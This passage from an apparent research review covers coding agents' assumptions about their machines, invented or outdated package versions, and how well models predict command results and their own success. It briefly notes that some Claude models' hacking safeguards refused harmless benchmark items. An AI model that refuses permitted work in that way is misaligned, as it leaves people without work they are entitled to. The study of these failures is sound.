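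The researchers told the agents to write for a clean Ubuntu 22.04 machine with only the language's own tools installed. They ran each project in a container that matched this description. If a project failed, they pasted the error into the conversation and let the agent try again, up to ten times.

| Agent | Python, first attempt | JavaScript, first attempt | C++, first attempt | C++, after repair |
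|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 86% | 96% | 36% | 100% |
| Codex | 88% | 88% | 44% | 94% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 32% | 84% | 80% | 98% |

In Java, Claude succeeded at the first attempt on only 18% of the tasks and Gemini on about half, while Codex's success rate was between its rates for C++ and Python. Outside C++, every agent reached 100% in every language after repair, except Gemini in Java, which reached 96%. Most repairs took one to three rounds.

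The differences between agents may not last. In the 2025 study, all of Gemini's Python projects and 80% of Claude's Java projects ran, compared with 32% and 18% in the later study. The tasks and possibly the models had changed between the studies. The prompt had also changed, and now required an exact version for every transitive dependency. An agent that does this from memory has to recall many more version numbers, and one wrong number can stop the install. This could explain part of the drop, but the later study did not compare prompts.

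### System libraries missing from the machine

The C++ failures are the most direct evidence of what agents assume is already installed. CMake, the standard build tool for C++, offers two common ways to use a library. The command `find_package` looks for a copy on the machine, and the build normally stops if a required library is missing. `FetchContent` downloads the library's source code and builds it with the project. The test container had a compiler, CMake, git and the zlib compression library, but not the development files for common libraries such as OpenSSL (encryption), libcurl (network transfers) or SQLite (databases).

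Vangala and Malik classified each failed first attempt by the error that ended it. Their system-library assumption rate is the share of these failures in which `find_package` could not find a system library.

| Agent | Failed first attempts (of 50) | Missing system library | Assumption rate | Later repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 32 | 28 | 87.5% | 28 |
| Codex | 28 | 5 | 17.9% | 5 |
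| Gemini Code Assist | 10 | 0 | 0% | none to repair |

Claude relied on a missing library in more than half of its C++ projects, although the researchers had told it that the machine was clean. Across the three agents, such cases made up 33 of 70 failures, slightly under half, though the paper's review of related work calls them the majority. Claude and Codex repaired all 33 once they had seen the error. They could evidently get these projects working, but at first they were wrong about what was installed on the machine.

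Vangala and Malik conclude that agents assume their machine is better equipped than it is, and suggest that agents learned this from code written on fully equipped development machines. Claude's results fit that explanation, but there are three reasons for caution.

The first is the container, which has almost nothing installed, so an agent can hardly make the mistake of assuming that too little is there. If it downloads a library that a normal machine would already have, the build works and nobody counts an error. A fair test of bias would also include well-equipped machines and count needless downloads. Many of Claude's 28 projects might have built right away on a typical developer's computer.

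C++ manifests also have no standard way to install a system library. The prompt asked for a README with setup instructions, so an agent could have used it to tell the user to install OpenSSL first. The test ran the code with its manifest, so such a project would still have counted as a failure.

Gemini never made this error. If training on code from well-equipped machines were enough to cause it, Gemini should have made it at least occasionally. The difference between the agents could come from habits, such as downloading libraries rather than looking for installed ones, as much as from beliefs about the machine. The evidence supports a strong tendency in one agent and a weak one in another, in one programming language.

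Agents can also make wrong assumptions about the project. *ResearchEnvBench* traced some missing modules to agents that assumed a repository used a single machine-learning framework, and so did not install JAX or TensorFlow when the code also needed them. A machine with those frameworks preinstalled would have hidden the agents' mistake about what the code required.

### Packages the program never uses

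Agents also list packages that their programs don't need. Vangala and Malik decided in advance which tasks a programmer could solve with the standard library alone. Claude added outside packages in 91.8% of these tasks, averaged over the four languages. Codex did so much less often in Python and JavaScript, but still did in more than half of these tasks in C++.

When an agent lists packages it doesn't need, it adds installs that can fail. Projects with longer manifests succeeded less often at the first attempt in Python, Java and C++, with rank correlations of −0.28, −0.26 and −0.41. In JavaScript the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Harder tasks may need more packages and also fail more often, so the correlations do not prove that the extra packages caused the failures.

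About 5% of declared packages in Python and Java were phantoms, compared with 49% in JavaScript. These rates depend on which code the test run executed. If a program uses one library for matrices and another for JSON files, a run that only multiplies matrices will make the JSON library look unnecessary.

The measure is unreliable for C++ because many C++ libraries are header-only. The compiler copies their code into the program, so there is no library file to open at run time. The JSON library nlohmann_json appeared in 65 successful manifests, but the tracing did not detect it in any run. The method counts only 5% of declared C++ packages as needed, which reflects the limits of the tracing far more than the agents' choices. The counts of missing system libraries do not have this problem because they come from build errors.

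A single manifest is also weak evidence of what an agent believes. Claude did every task three times in fresh conversations and never declared the same set of packages all three times, in any language. Two of its manifests for the same task shared, on average, between 7% and 14% of the packages that appeared in either.

### Packages and versions that do not exist

A manifest can also name a package that nobody has published. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often five models name such packages. Each model answered nearly 40,000 Python and JavaScript programming questions without tools. Churilov extracted the package names from install commands and import statements, then looked them up in PyPI and npm, the JavaScript registry.

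| Model | Invented, share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest share of affected answers partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. The five models' rates are close to the 5.2% average that Spracklen and colleagues found for commercial models in 2024. Open models averaged 21.7% in that study, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, now has a rate similar to the others. Small models that run on a user's own computer may still do worse. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names from such models as invented, and about half of those, or 11% of all the names, were absent from PyPI.

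An invented package name normally causes an immediate error, which an agent can see and correct. A wrong name is more dangerous when a package with that name exists. The other half of the flagged names in *Names Can Hurt* belonged to real PyPI entries with suspicious metadata, such as "pil" and "skimage", whose names resemble the well-known projects Pillow and scikit-image. Such a package may install successfully but not provide what the program needs. Attackers can also register names that models tend to invent. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware.

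Models invent versions more often than packages. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* asked ten models to write a version number beside each imported library, and in 11.23% of library uses the version matched no published release. Most of these versions looked plausible. For example, several models gave opencv-python 4.8.0, but the real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74. The error only arises when a model names a version, because pip otherwise chooses an existing release. GPT-5.4 named one for 95% of libraries when asked to write versions beside imports, but for only 6% when it wrote an ordinary requirements.txt.

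The rate was higher still for upgrade recommendations. Sonatype's *Trust At Machine Scale* reports that 27.76% of 36,870 recommendations by GPT-5, working without live registry data, named versions that did not exist. Digital Today dates the recommendations to June to August 2025. Sonatype sells dependency management tools, so it has an interest in the result, but a high rate is plausible because upgrades call for recent releases. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, the typical version a model named was 9 to 31 months older than the end of its training data.

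All these rates are for models that answer from memory. A coding agent can look packages up, and it may rarely need to choose a new one. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 code changes submitted by agents added a dependency. Of the changes that did, three-quarters specified a version.

In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) tested two current agents with their usual tools, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They counted outdated versions, a milder fault than nonexistent ones because an old release usually still installs. Claude declared an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek in 39%. None of these were PyPI or npm runs, where the agents mostly used commands that fetch the newest release. GitHub Actions, a service for automating builds and tests, has no such command,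 and both agents declared outdated versions in all 30 of their runs with it. In Maven, Claude looked up versions online in 24 of 30 runs and declared an outdated one in six, while DeepSeek looked them up in 14 and declared an outdated one in 19.

The agents chose some outdated versions deliberately, for compatibility. Both agents chose an old release of a Go library because newer ones required a later version of Go than the machine had. For a Kotlin project that had to run on Java 7, DeepSeek tried successively older Kotlin releases until one built.

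Relying on memory can also make an agent too pessimistic. Sharma and colleagues built a tool that checks each declared dependency against its registry, blocks outdated or invented ones and suggests the latest release. In 11 runs, DeepSeek treated these suggestions as a possible attack because the releases were newer than its training data. It sometimes checked and accepted them, but in one run it concluded that version 7 of a GitHub action did not exist, although the latest release was 7.0.1. Claude applied the same suggestions without objection, probably because its software labels such messages as trusted feedback. OpenCode, the software running DeepSeek, passed them on as an error of unknown origin.

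## Predicting the result of a command before it runs

Asking a model what a command will return tests its expectations more directly than examining a manifest does. An overly optimistic model will predict a normal result for a command that actually stops with an error.

In *GlobeBench*, Saban and colleagues compare models' predictions of a command's result with the responses of real environments, such as a Linux container, a database or a text game. The model first sees a session history, with a median length of about 27,000 tokens (word fragments) for GPT-6 Astra. Each history includes at least six earlier responses, so the model can see how the environment usually responds. A prediction passes only if the whole response is right. GPT-6 Astra did best of the 20 models, passing 49.57% of the items, and Grok 4.6 came second with 28.13%.

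Predicting whether an action will succeed is much easier than predicting its result, so the false-success rate is only 6.58% and the false-error rate 1.21%. Both are shares of decisions, where a decision is one model's answer to one item. Of the failed answers on the 1,477 items where the action succeeds, 68% correctly predicted success but described the result wrongly. An agent can make the same mistake with installs if it correctly expects a package manager to finish without an error but is wrong about which versions will end up on the machine.

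In a text game, Qwen 3.8 Max wrongly predicted that the player would craft one more charge for a banana. The attempt failed because earlier turns had used up the quota. The action looked fine on its own, but the limit that ruled it out had appeared eleven turns earlier. A coding agent could similarly expect a large install to succeed after earlier downloads had nearly filled the disk.

### When predictions lean towards success

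False errors outnumber false successes in *GlobeBench*, even though the false-success rate is higher, because only 9.5% of items end in an error. If the share of failures were large enough, false successes would outnumber false errors, and a short calculation gives that threshold.

Let $q$ be the share of commands that fail, $s$ the false-success rate and $e$ the false-error rate. Out of all commands, the model wrongly predicts success for a share $qs$ and wrongly predicts an error for a share $(1-q)e$. If every answer is a clear yes or no, the difference between them is also the amount by which predicted successes exceed real ones:

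$$\text{predicted success share} - \text{real success share} = qs - (1-q)e$$

This is the yes-or-no version of overconfidence. It is zero when

$$q^{*} = \frac{e}{s+e} = \frac{0.0121}{0.0658+0.0121} \approx 0.155$$

At these rates, predictions overestimate success overall only when more than about 15.5% of commands fail. Failure is far more common in some kinds of work. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 500,000 machine-learning programs written by agents, and 59% crashed or ran out of time. The table applies the *GlobeBench* rates to that failure rate and three others.

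| Share of commands that fail | False successes per 1,000 commands | False errors per 1,000 commands |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% (*GlobeBench*) | 6 | 11 |
| 15.5% (break-even) | 10 | 10 |
| 30% | 20 | 8 |
| 59% (*MLE-World* programs) | 39 | 5 |

The same model would look slightly pessimistic in the first row and strongly optimistic in the last. The table keeps the two error rates fixed as the share of failures changes. In practice, the rates are unlikely to stay exactly the same, because different kinds of work fail in different ways.

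It is unclear whether installs fail more or less often than the break-even point. In *EnvBench*, 81% of the JVM setup scripts that GPT-4o wrote in a single request stopped with an error, but each script contains many commands, so the failure rate per command may be much lower and close to break-even. For example, if each of ten commands has an independent 15% chance of failing, at least one fails in 80% of scripts. Counting silent failures as well would raise the share of commands that fail.

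### Errors whose cause the model can see

*GlobeBench* was not designed to test installs, and its error items are probably easier to predict than most failed installs. Saban and colleagues ran automatic checks on every item, including one that requires the history to show all the information needed to predict the outcome. This check makes grading fair, but it excludes many of the failures that matter for installs. For example, sounddevice can install properly and then stop because PortAudio is missing. If nothing in the session had mentioned PortAudio, that item would not pass the check.

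The errors are also very similar, as a single template produced 89 of the 155 error items. It replaces the name of something that exists, often a file, with a plausible name for something that doesn't, usually by recombining parts of real file names. The model has to detect that the history contains no such file. The nearest equivalent in an install is a mistyped file name in `pip install -r`, which an agent can catch by comparing it with a directory listing. The benchmark has no equivalent of a package that fails to download, because its containers run without network access.

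Models passed 53% of decisions on error items and 16% on the others. This gap may not mean that models are better at predicting errors than successes, because the error items have short answers that depend on recent events, while many of the others require a long report on a state that has been changing for hundreds of turns. Among templates that produce both kinds of item, the gap is 4.57 points.

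The two error rates also depend on which answers count. Of the 32,640 decisions, 3,786 contain no usable answer, nearly all because four Claude models refused. Those models' safeguards against hacking also block some harmless requests. In roughly 4,200 other answers, all on successful items, the model's text doesn't show whether it expected success or an error. Both groups stay in the denominators, which makes both rates look lower.

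Leaving out the unusable answers raises the false-success rate to about 7.3% and the false-error rate to about 1.4%, which moves the break-even point from 15.5% to 16%. Also leaving out the unclear answers raises the false-error rate to about 1.6%. Anywhere from none to about 950 answers on the error items could be unclear, so the false-success rate would be between 7.3% and 11%, and the break-even point between 13% and 18%. The 15.5% figure is therefore reasonably stable for this benchmark, but it may not hold for other kinds of command.

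Models also sometimes predict failures that would not happen. According to Saban and colleagues, *EnvSimBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Liu, Hui and others, documents cases where a model simulating an environment invents a constraint violation and blocks an action that the real environment would have accepted. Saban and colleagues don't say how common this is. Such mistakes would be easy to overlook in everyday use, because an agent that wrongly predicts a failed install and tries something else never gets an error message correcting it, whereas running the command usually exposes a false prediction of success. DeepSeek wrongly treated version 7 of a GitHub action as nonexistent, and researchers found the error only because they were checking the model's dependencies against the registry.

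### Judging whole programs

Studies of program verification show a stronger lean, though the question they ask is only partly comparable. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, gave 14 models 500 tasks, each with a C program and a property, such as that the program never accesses memory it shouldn't or that it always terminates. The model had to say whether the property holds. Formal verification tools established the right answers, and the property holds in exactly half of the tasks.

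Every model was better at confirming properties that hold than at detecting violations. Claude Opus 4.7, the best at both, was right on 98.3% of the properties that hold and 92.0% of the violations. Four models found fewer than half of the violations, although they were right on more than 84% of the properties that hold. Bayer and colleagues analysed 1,069 missed violations. If these come from one run of each model on the 250 violated properties, the models missed about 31% of the violations overall.

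Half of the properties in the test are violated, which is well above any plausible break-even point, so missed violations are bound to outnumber false alarms. In the original collection of tasks, about 20% are violated. The next table shows what the same accuracy would mean at that rate. It treats every wrong answer as a wrong verdict, though the researchers also counted unreadable and timed-out answers as wrong.

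| Model | Violations missed | False alarms | Misses per false alarm, 50% violated | Misses per false alarm, 20% violated | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.0% | 1.7% | 4.7 | 1.2 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.6% | 9.3% | 5.4 | 1.4 | 15.5% |

The two models differ greatly in accuracy but have similar break-even points, close to the one for *GlobeBench*. Three figures are too few to suggest a general rule, but they show that a ratio of missed failures to false alarms means little without the share of cases that fail. On the original mix of tasks, both models would be only slightly biased towards "holds".

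The bias toward predicting that a property holds grows with the length of the program. Qwen3-32B found 90.0% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines and 32.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Claude Opus 4.7 fell to 77.7% in the longer group. For most models, accuracy on properties that hold stayed about the same, so nearly all the additional errors were missed violations.

Bayer and colleagues had a language model sort the 1,069 misses by cause. In 44% the models overlooked the special case that triggers the violation, and in 19% they made a mistake in logic or arithmetic. In 27% they found the bug but argued that it was harmless. One test program repeatedly subtracts 2 from a number that cannot be negative, and stops when the number reaches zero. If the number is odd, it skips past zero and wraps round to a very large value, so the program never stops. Mistral Large 3 noticed the wrapping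 but concluded that the number must reach zero eventually.

These misses differ somewhat from expecting a command to work. A property counts as violated if any possible input breaks it, so a program can violate one and still run correctly almost every time, and a prediction that a single ordinary run will succeed would often be right. A prediction about an install only concerns whether it works once, on one machine. Of the five causes, the habit of explaining away a problem already noticed carries over most easily, for instance to an agent that reads a compatibility warning and continues anyway.

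The researchers also reduced the lean through training. They ran a symbolic execution engine, which follows a program's paths without fixing its inputs, on ordinary open-source C code. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 3,208 traces in which the engine had proved that a bug occurs on every feasible input. The trained model detected 56.7% of violations, up from 49.4%, and 67.3% when it could also reason step by step before answering. Step-by-step reasoning without the traces did not help. Accuracy on properties that hold fell from 90.7% to 78.0%, but only because more answers ran past the length limit. Among readable answers it barely changed, so the model had not simply become more likely to report bugs. Training on the C files without the traces made results worse, as did training on all 34,495 traces, including those that show no bug.

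Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, tested a smaller question, whether a model given the rules of a language can tell that a program will stop with an error. They used a small language similar to C. They started with 491 valid programs and made broken versions of each, using five kinds of error, such as dividing by zero or using a variable before declaring it. The model receives the grammar, the formal rules and a program, and must answer "success" or "error" and name the broken rule if there is one.

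To test whether the models use the rules, the researchers changed some of them. In one version, plus and minus swap meanings. Suppose $n$ is 3 and a program calculates the remainder of 10 divided by $(n + n)$. Under the changed rules the divisor is zero, so the program stops, but a model that reads the plus sign in the usual way will predict success. If the program has $(n - n)$ instead, that model will wrongly predict failure, since the divisor is now 6.

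Marinov and colleagues found that the models, all open-source, relied on what they had learned in training rather than on the rules they were given. They did especially badly when the rules had changed, and worse on longer and more complex programs. As the example shows, this reliance can cause errors in either direction, so the finding does not in itself show optimism. It does suggest that an agent running an install may expect a command to do what it usually does, even when the session shows that the machine is unusual.

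### Models trained on recorded runs

General-purpose models learn what commands return mostly as a by-product of training. Some researchers train models specifically to predict command output, because running programs is slow and prediction takes little compute.

*MLE-World* predicts what a machine-learning program will print. Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 497,056 programs that agents had written for 17 competition tasks, along with the result of running each one. The input is the program, a summary of the data, the time limit, and a list of the installed packages with their versions. The model first outputs a label for either the type of error or a clean run, and then writes the expected output. The package list makes its task easier than an agent's on an unfamiliar machine, because it shows from the start whether a Python package is missing.

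The researchers kept failed runs in the training data because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where agents most need a prediction. They then tested their model on 1,700 new programs for the same tasks and compared it with two much larger models that had no such training.

| Predictor | Error type right, including "no error" | Kind of crash right | Output right |
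|---|---|---|---|
| *MLE-World* | 86.4% | 76.4% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2% | 48.2% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 27.5% | 13.2% | 17.8% |
| Always the task's most common outcome | 34.2% | – | – |

The third column does not give a false-success rate, because a wrong answer about a crash may either miss the crash or give the wrong cause. Even so, *MLE-World* predicts crashes far better than the untrained models do. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which wrote many of the training programs, did worse on error types than a rule that always predicts the most common outcome for the task.

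*MLE-World*'s accuracy depends mostly on whether its input shows the cause of a failure. It predicted every syntax error, although these make up only 8.2% of the crashes it learned from, because syntax errors are visible in the code. It did worst on timeouts, which require an estimate of how long training will take on that machine. Installs probably follow the same pattern, with conflicts between listed versions easier to predict than slow builds or missing system libraries.

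Part of its advantage comes from training on the same tasks. On three tasks that the researchers left out of training, it predicted the output correctly 53.3% of the time, against 42.1% for DeepSeek, so its lead fell from 37 percentage points to 11. For an agent, setting up a project that nobody has logged before is more like these held-out tasks.

*MLE-World* also gives a probability for each error type and for a clean run, which few of these systems do. Its predictions matched the real run more often when it was more confident. This shows that its confidence helps separate correct predictions from wrong ones, but not that its probabilities are calibrated. An agent can still use that confidence by running the programs with uncertain predictions and relying on the prediction for some of the rest. This reduced the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40%, with broadly similar results.

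In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to simulate terminals, search engines, phones and other environments, using more than ten million recorded sessions and three stages of training. The model first learned to predict the environment's responses in recorded sessions, then learned from examples to reason step by step before predicting. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded predictions that another model or a fixed program scored as close to the real response. While preparing the data, the researchers skipped turns in which an agent was stuck in a loop of errors and retries. This removed some failures from the data, but they did not measure whether it made the predictions more optimistic.

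The model sometimes traces an environment failure through several steps. In one example, the session history already shows that Node.js is missing, and the command requests data from a local web server and pipes the reply to a formatting program. The model infers that the server never started, so the request will fail silently and the formatting program will receive no input and report an error. A person debugging the setup would reason the same way from that history.

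On terminal sessions, the larger version scored 57.7 out of 100 for similarity to the real response. The same model before this training scored 55.3, GPT-5.4 scored 53.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.2. These scores are weak evidence of whether the model foresees failed installs. They combine all terminal commands, and the judge accepts any plausible version number for software that was already on the machine, because a simulator could not know the real one. But whether an install works may depend on the real version.

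*GlobeBench* tested the smaller version of the model, which did poorly on errors. The smaller version gave the right response on 47 of the 155 error items, compared with 145 for GPT-6 Astra. On 112 items that test whether a simulator returns errors exactly when the real system does, it passed 11, while the median general-purpose model passed about 61. The benchmark did not include the model it was trained from, so the training may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

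Zuo and colleagues also tested predictions in a setting closer to ordinary agent work. They had an agent attempt Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, before and after training it to predict environments. Whenever the agent explicitly predicted in its reasoning what would happen next, they checked the prediction against the result. Before the training, 69.9% of these predictions were right, and afterwards 78.3% were. The figures cover only predictions the agent volunteered, and they do not separate unexpected failures from unexpected successes.

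One task, setting up a mailing list, shows what such a prediction can change. The mail server rejected messages to the list because it did not recognise the address. Before the training, the agent predicted that a new routing rule would be enough, tried several variations and ran out of time. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before applying the routing rule. It added the address to the table of known recipients, and all the tests passed. The first prediction was too hopeful, but its immediate cause was a misunderstanding of the order in which the server processes messages.

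A simulator can get some of its knowledge from reference material instead of training. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a model that was not trained as a simulator a reference book compiled from recorded sessions, along with a running record of the current session. The record is needed because some actions have no visible effect until later. Deleting a file prints nothing, but a command that reads the file ten turns later should fail. If the record has no entry for something, the simulator treats it as unknown instead of assuming it is present or absent. Claude did not take this care when it assumed that a bare test machine had OpenSSL. On terminal sessions and six other environments, the method produced responses closer to the real ones than ordinary prompting did.

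### Testing predictions about installs

A direct test on installs would have to include causes that the model cannot see. For example, researchers could record a session up to the point where an agent has installed sounddevice and is about to import it, then run the import on ten machines, only three of which have PortAudio, the library sounddevice needs. If nothing in the session mentions PortAudio, the model has the same information in all ten cases and will tend to give the same answer. That answer doesn't show whether the model understands its situation. Predicting success would be wrong on the seven machines without PortAudio, a false-success rate of 100%, and predicting an error would be wrong on the other three, a false-error rate of 100%.

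Researchers could test calibration by asking a model for the probability that a command will succeed. If installing a package that needs the PortAudio library succeeds on 30% of the test machines, a model that predicts 30% is calibrated, and one that predicts 90% is overconfident by 60 points. The researchers would have to decide which machines to include, because PortAudio may be common on ordinary developers' computers, where 90% could be the right answer. They could then let the model run one command before predicting, and see whether it uses that command to look for PortAudio.

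## Estimating whether a whole task will succeed

An agent predicting the result of one command mainly needs to know how the machine will respond. Estimating its chance of finishing a whole task also requires it to judge how hard the task is, how good it is at such work and how many of its own mistakes it will fix. Three studies have asked coding agents to estimate this chance and compared the estimates with the results.

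None of the three studies used install tasks. Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real problems in software projects. A solution changes 107 lines across four files on average. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, used short Python functions and 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier collection of the same kind. Suvarna and colleagues came closest to setup work, with terminal tasks in which the agent types commands to configure systems, manage services, repair projects and process data.

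### Estimates before the work starts

For estimates made before the work began, Kaddour and colleagues let a model read the repository but not run code or change files. Suvarna and colleagues gave models only the task description. They used two sets of terminal tasks, OpenThoughts-TBLite with 100 tasks and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 89. They ran each model up to 32 times per task, which gives a much more precise success rate than a single attempt.

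| Tasks | Model | True success rate | Mean estimate | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 35 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 37 |
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 |
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% | 15 |
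| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% | 24 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% | 41 |

(Apart from Gemini's 99%, the mean estimates here are the success rate plus the published overconfidence.)

Every model overestimated its chance of success. On TBLite, the three mean estimates lie within nine points of each other, while the success rates differ by up to 31 points. Qwen3.5-9B is the most overconfident, mainly because it fails more often. Its estimates are no higher than those of GLM-5.2, a model about 80 times its size. Tmax-9B, which is Qwen3.5-9B with extra training on terminal work, has a success rate 13 points higher than Qwen's and a mean estimate three points lower.

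The models' estimates on terminal tasks fall as the tasks get harder. From TBLite to the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, success rates drop by 11 to 23 points and estimates by 9 to 21. The task descriptions evidently gave the models enough information to lower their estimates, but those estimates were already too high on TBLite. On SWE-bench Pro, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to separate easy tasks from hard ones.

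On the Terminal-Bench task where Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both gave themselves an 88% chance, Qwen failed all 32 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 9% would fail all 32 only about one time in 20, so Qwen's estimate was almost certainly too high by nearly 80 points. When a weak and a strong model give the same number, they are probably judging how hard the description sounds and taking little account of their own ability. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) supports this reading, finding that a model's difficulty estimates predict another model's performance about as well as its own. But the two models don't always agree. On mlflow-register, Qwen gave itself 18%, while GLM-5.2 gave itself 96% and succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts.

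Barkan and colleagues found the same optimism on much smaller tasks. They used 1,140 problems from BigCodeBench, each solvable with a single Python function. They asked each model to estimate its chance of success without solving the problem, and warned that failing later would be "a very costly mistake". They switched off the models' reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the problem first and then rate its answer. All the models they tested, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, still overestimated their success rates, though most gave somewhat higher estimates to problems they could solve.

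### Decisions when failure has a cost

A stated probability might have little to do with how a model acts. To find out, Barkan and colleagues offered models paid work. For each Python problem, the model could decline, or accept and earn \$1 for a correct solution and lose \$1 for a wrong one. If its chance of success is $p$, the expected profit in dollars from accepting is

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p) \cdot 1 = 2p - 1$$

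so accepting pays when $p$ is above 50%. Each model received nine offers in a row and could see how its earlier attempts had gone. The researchers chose the problems so that half were ones every model could solve and half were ones no model could. Accepting everything would earn nothing on average, and perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profit rose. Its estimates had fallen slightly, and because it was risk-averse, it declined many more offers. It had not become better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Every model was still somewhat optimistic after eight offers, half of them unsolvable, with a mean estimate above 50%.

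The models' stated estimates guided their decisions. For each model, a cut-off on its own estimate, adjusted for how much money it had so far, reproduced nearly all its choices. The models therefore made roughly sensible decisions from probabilities that were too high. A coding agent that starts a long, hopeless build may be doing the same. The decision is probably harder in ordinary work, where few tasks divide so cleanly into those every model can do and those none can.

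### Estimates during the work

An agent learns more as it works, so its estimates should improve. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by having a second agent, built on the same model, judge each run after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. In the table, the mean estimates from these three points appear between those from before and after the work.

| Model (true success rate) | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After |
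|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence falls throughout the run and recovers once the work is complete. Kaddour and colleagues call the fall "cold feet". It brings average confidence closer to the true success rates, with Claude's average ending up ten points below its rate. But it does little to identify which runs will fail. Estimates for eventual successes and failures stayed within about five points of each other. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on runs that succeeded and 38 on runs that failed, although it should fall more on failures. At the 75% mark, AUROC was 0.53 for GPT and 0.52 for Claude, close to chance. Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but only 22 of its runs succeeded, so that improvement is uncertain.

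Barkan and colleagues obtained nearly the opposite result on SWE-bench Verified. They allowed each agent 70 tool calls (commands or edits) and asked for an estimate after every one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' estimates rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail. This made the estimates more informative early in the run and less informative later, when the estimates for failed tasks had caught up.

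The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | SWE-bench Pro: confidence falls | SWE-bench Verified: confidence rises for several models |
|---|---|---|
| Who estimates | A second agent built on the same model | The agent doing the work |
| What it sees | The task and the run so far | Its own session |
| When | At three points before the run ends | After every tool call, and after submission |
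| What the prompt stresses | Whether the approach is sound, and signs of confusion | Giving accurate estimates |

Much of the conflict may come from when the estimates were made. At all three of Kaddour and colleagues' checkpoints, the work is unfinished. Barkan and colleagues let agents submit early and carried each agent's last estimate forward to the remaining steps, so their average at the fiftieth tool call includes runs that the agent already considers complete. Those runs resemble the ones in the "After" column above, where estimates are high again. If agents doubt half-written solutions but trust finished ones, that would explain both results.

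The prompt could matter too, because a reviewer told to look for signs of confusion is likely to find some. An agent may also be slower to question an approach it chose itself. Neither study varied these conditions separately, and the two used different models and tasks, so the cause is still unclear.

Models can also be optimistic when asked about a recorded run, which makes it less likely that doubt comes simply from asking outside the run. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs on tasks that included SWE-bench problems, puzzles and searches. They replayed each run to the same model turn by turn, and asked it each time how much more of its budget the task would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In failed runs, the models still considered the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they mostly declared it impossible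 only in the last 20%. However, the question was different here, because a model had to declare a task impossible outright and could not just lower a percentage.

The first steps of a run may also give little sign of whether it will fail. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) used 147,002 coding-agent runs to train several predictors to recognise failing runs from their first steps. Among attempts at the same task, the predictors did no better than chance. They could distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, but nearly all of that information was already in the task description. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) likewise trained an agent to rank tasks better at its first step, but its ranking of attempts at the same task did not improve. Setup runs might be easier to judge, because a missing compiler often produces an explicit error early on, but neither study examines such runs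 separately.

### Reviewing finished work

After the work, the reviewing agent in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment sees the proposed change and can explore the modified project, but still cannot run it. On average it gives 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the excess over the true rates is between 34 and 55 points. Its ranking of the attempts is also poor:

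| AUROC (95% interval) | Before the work | After the work | After, when asked to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
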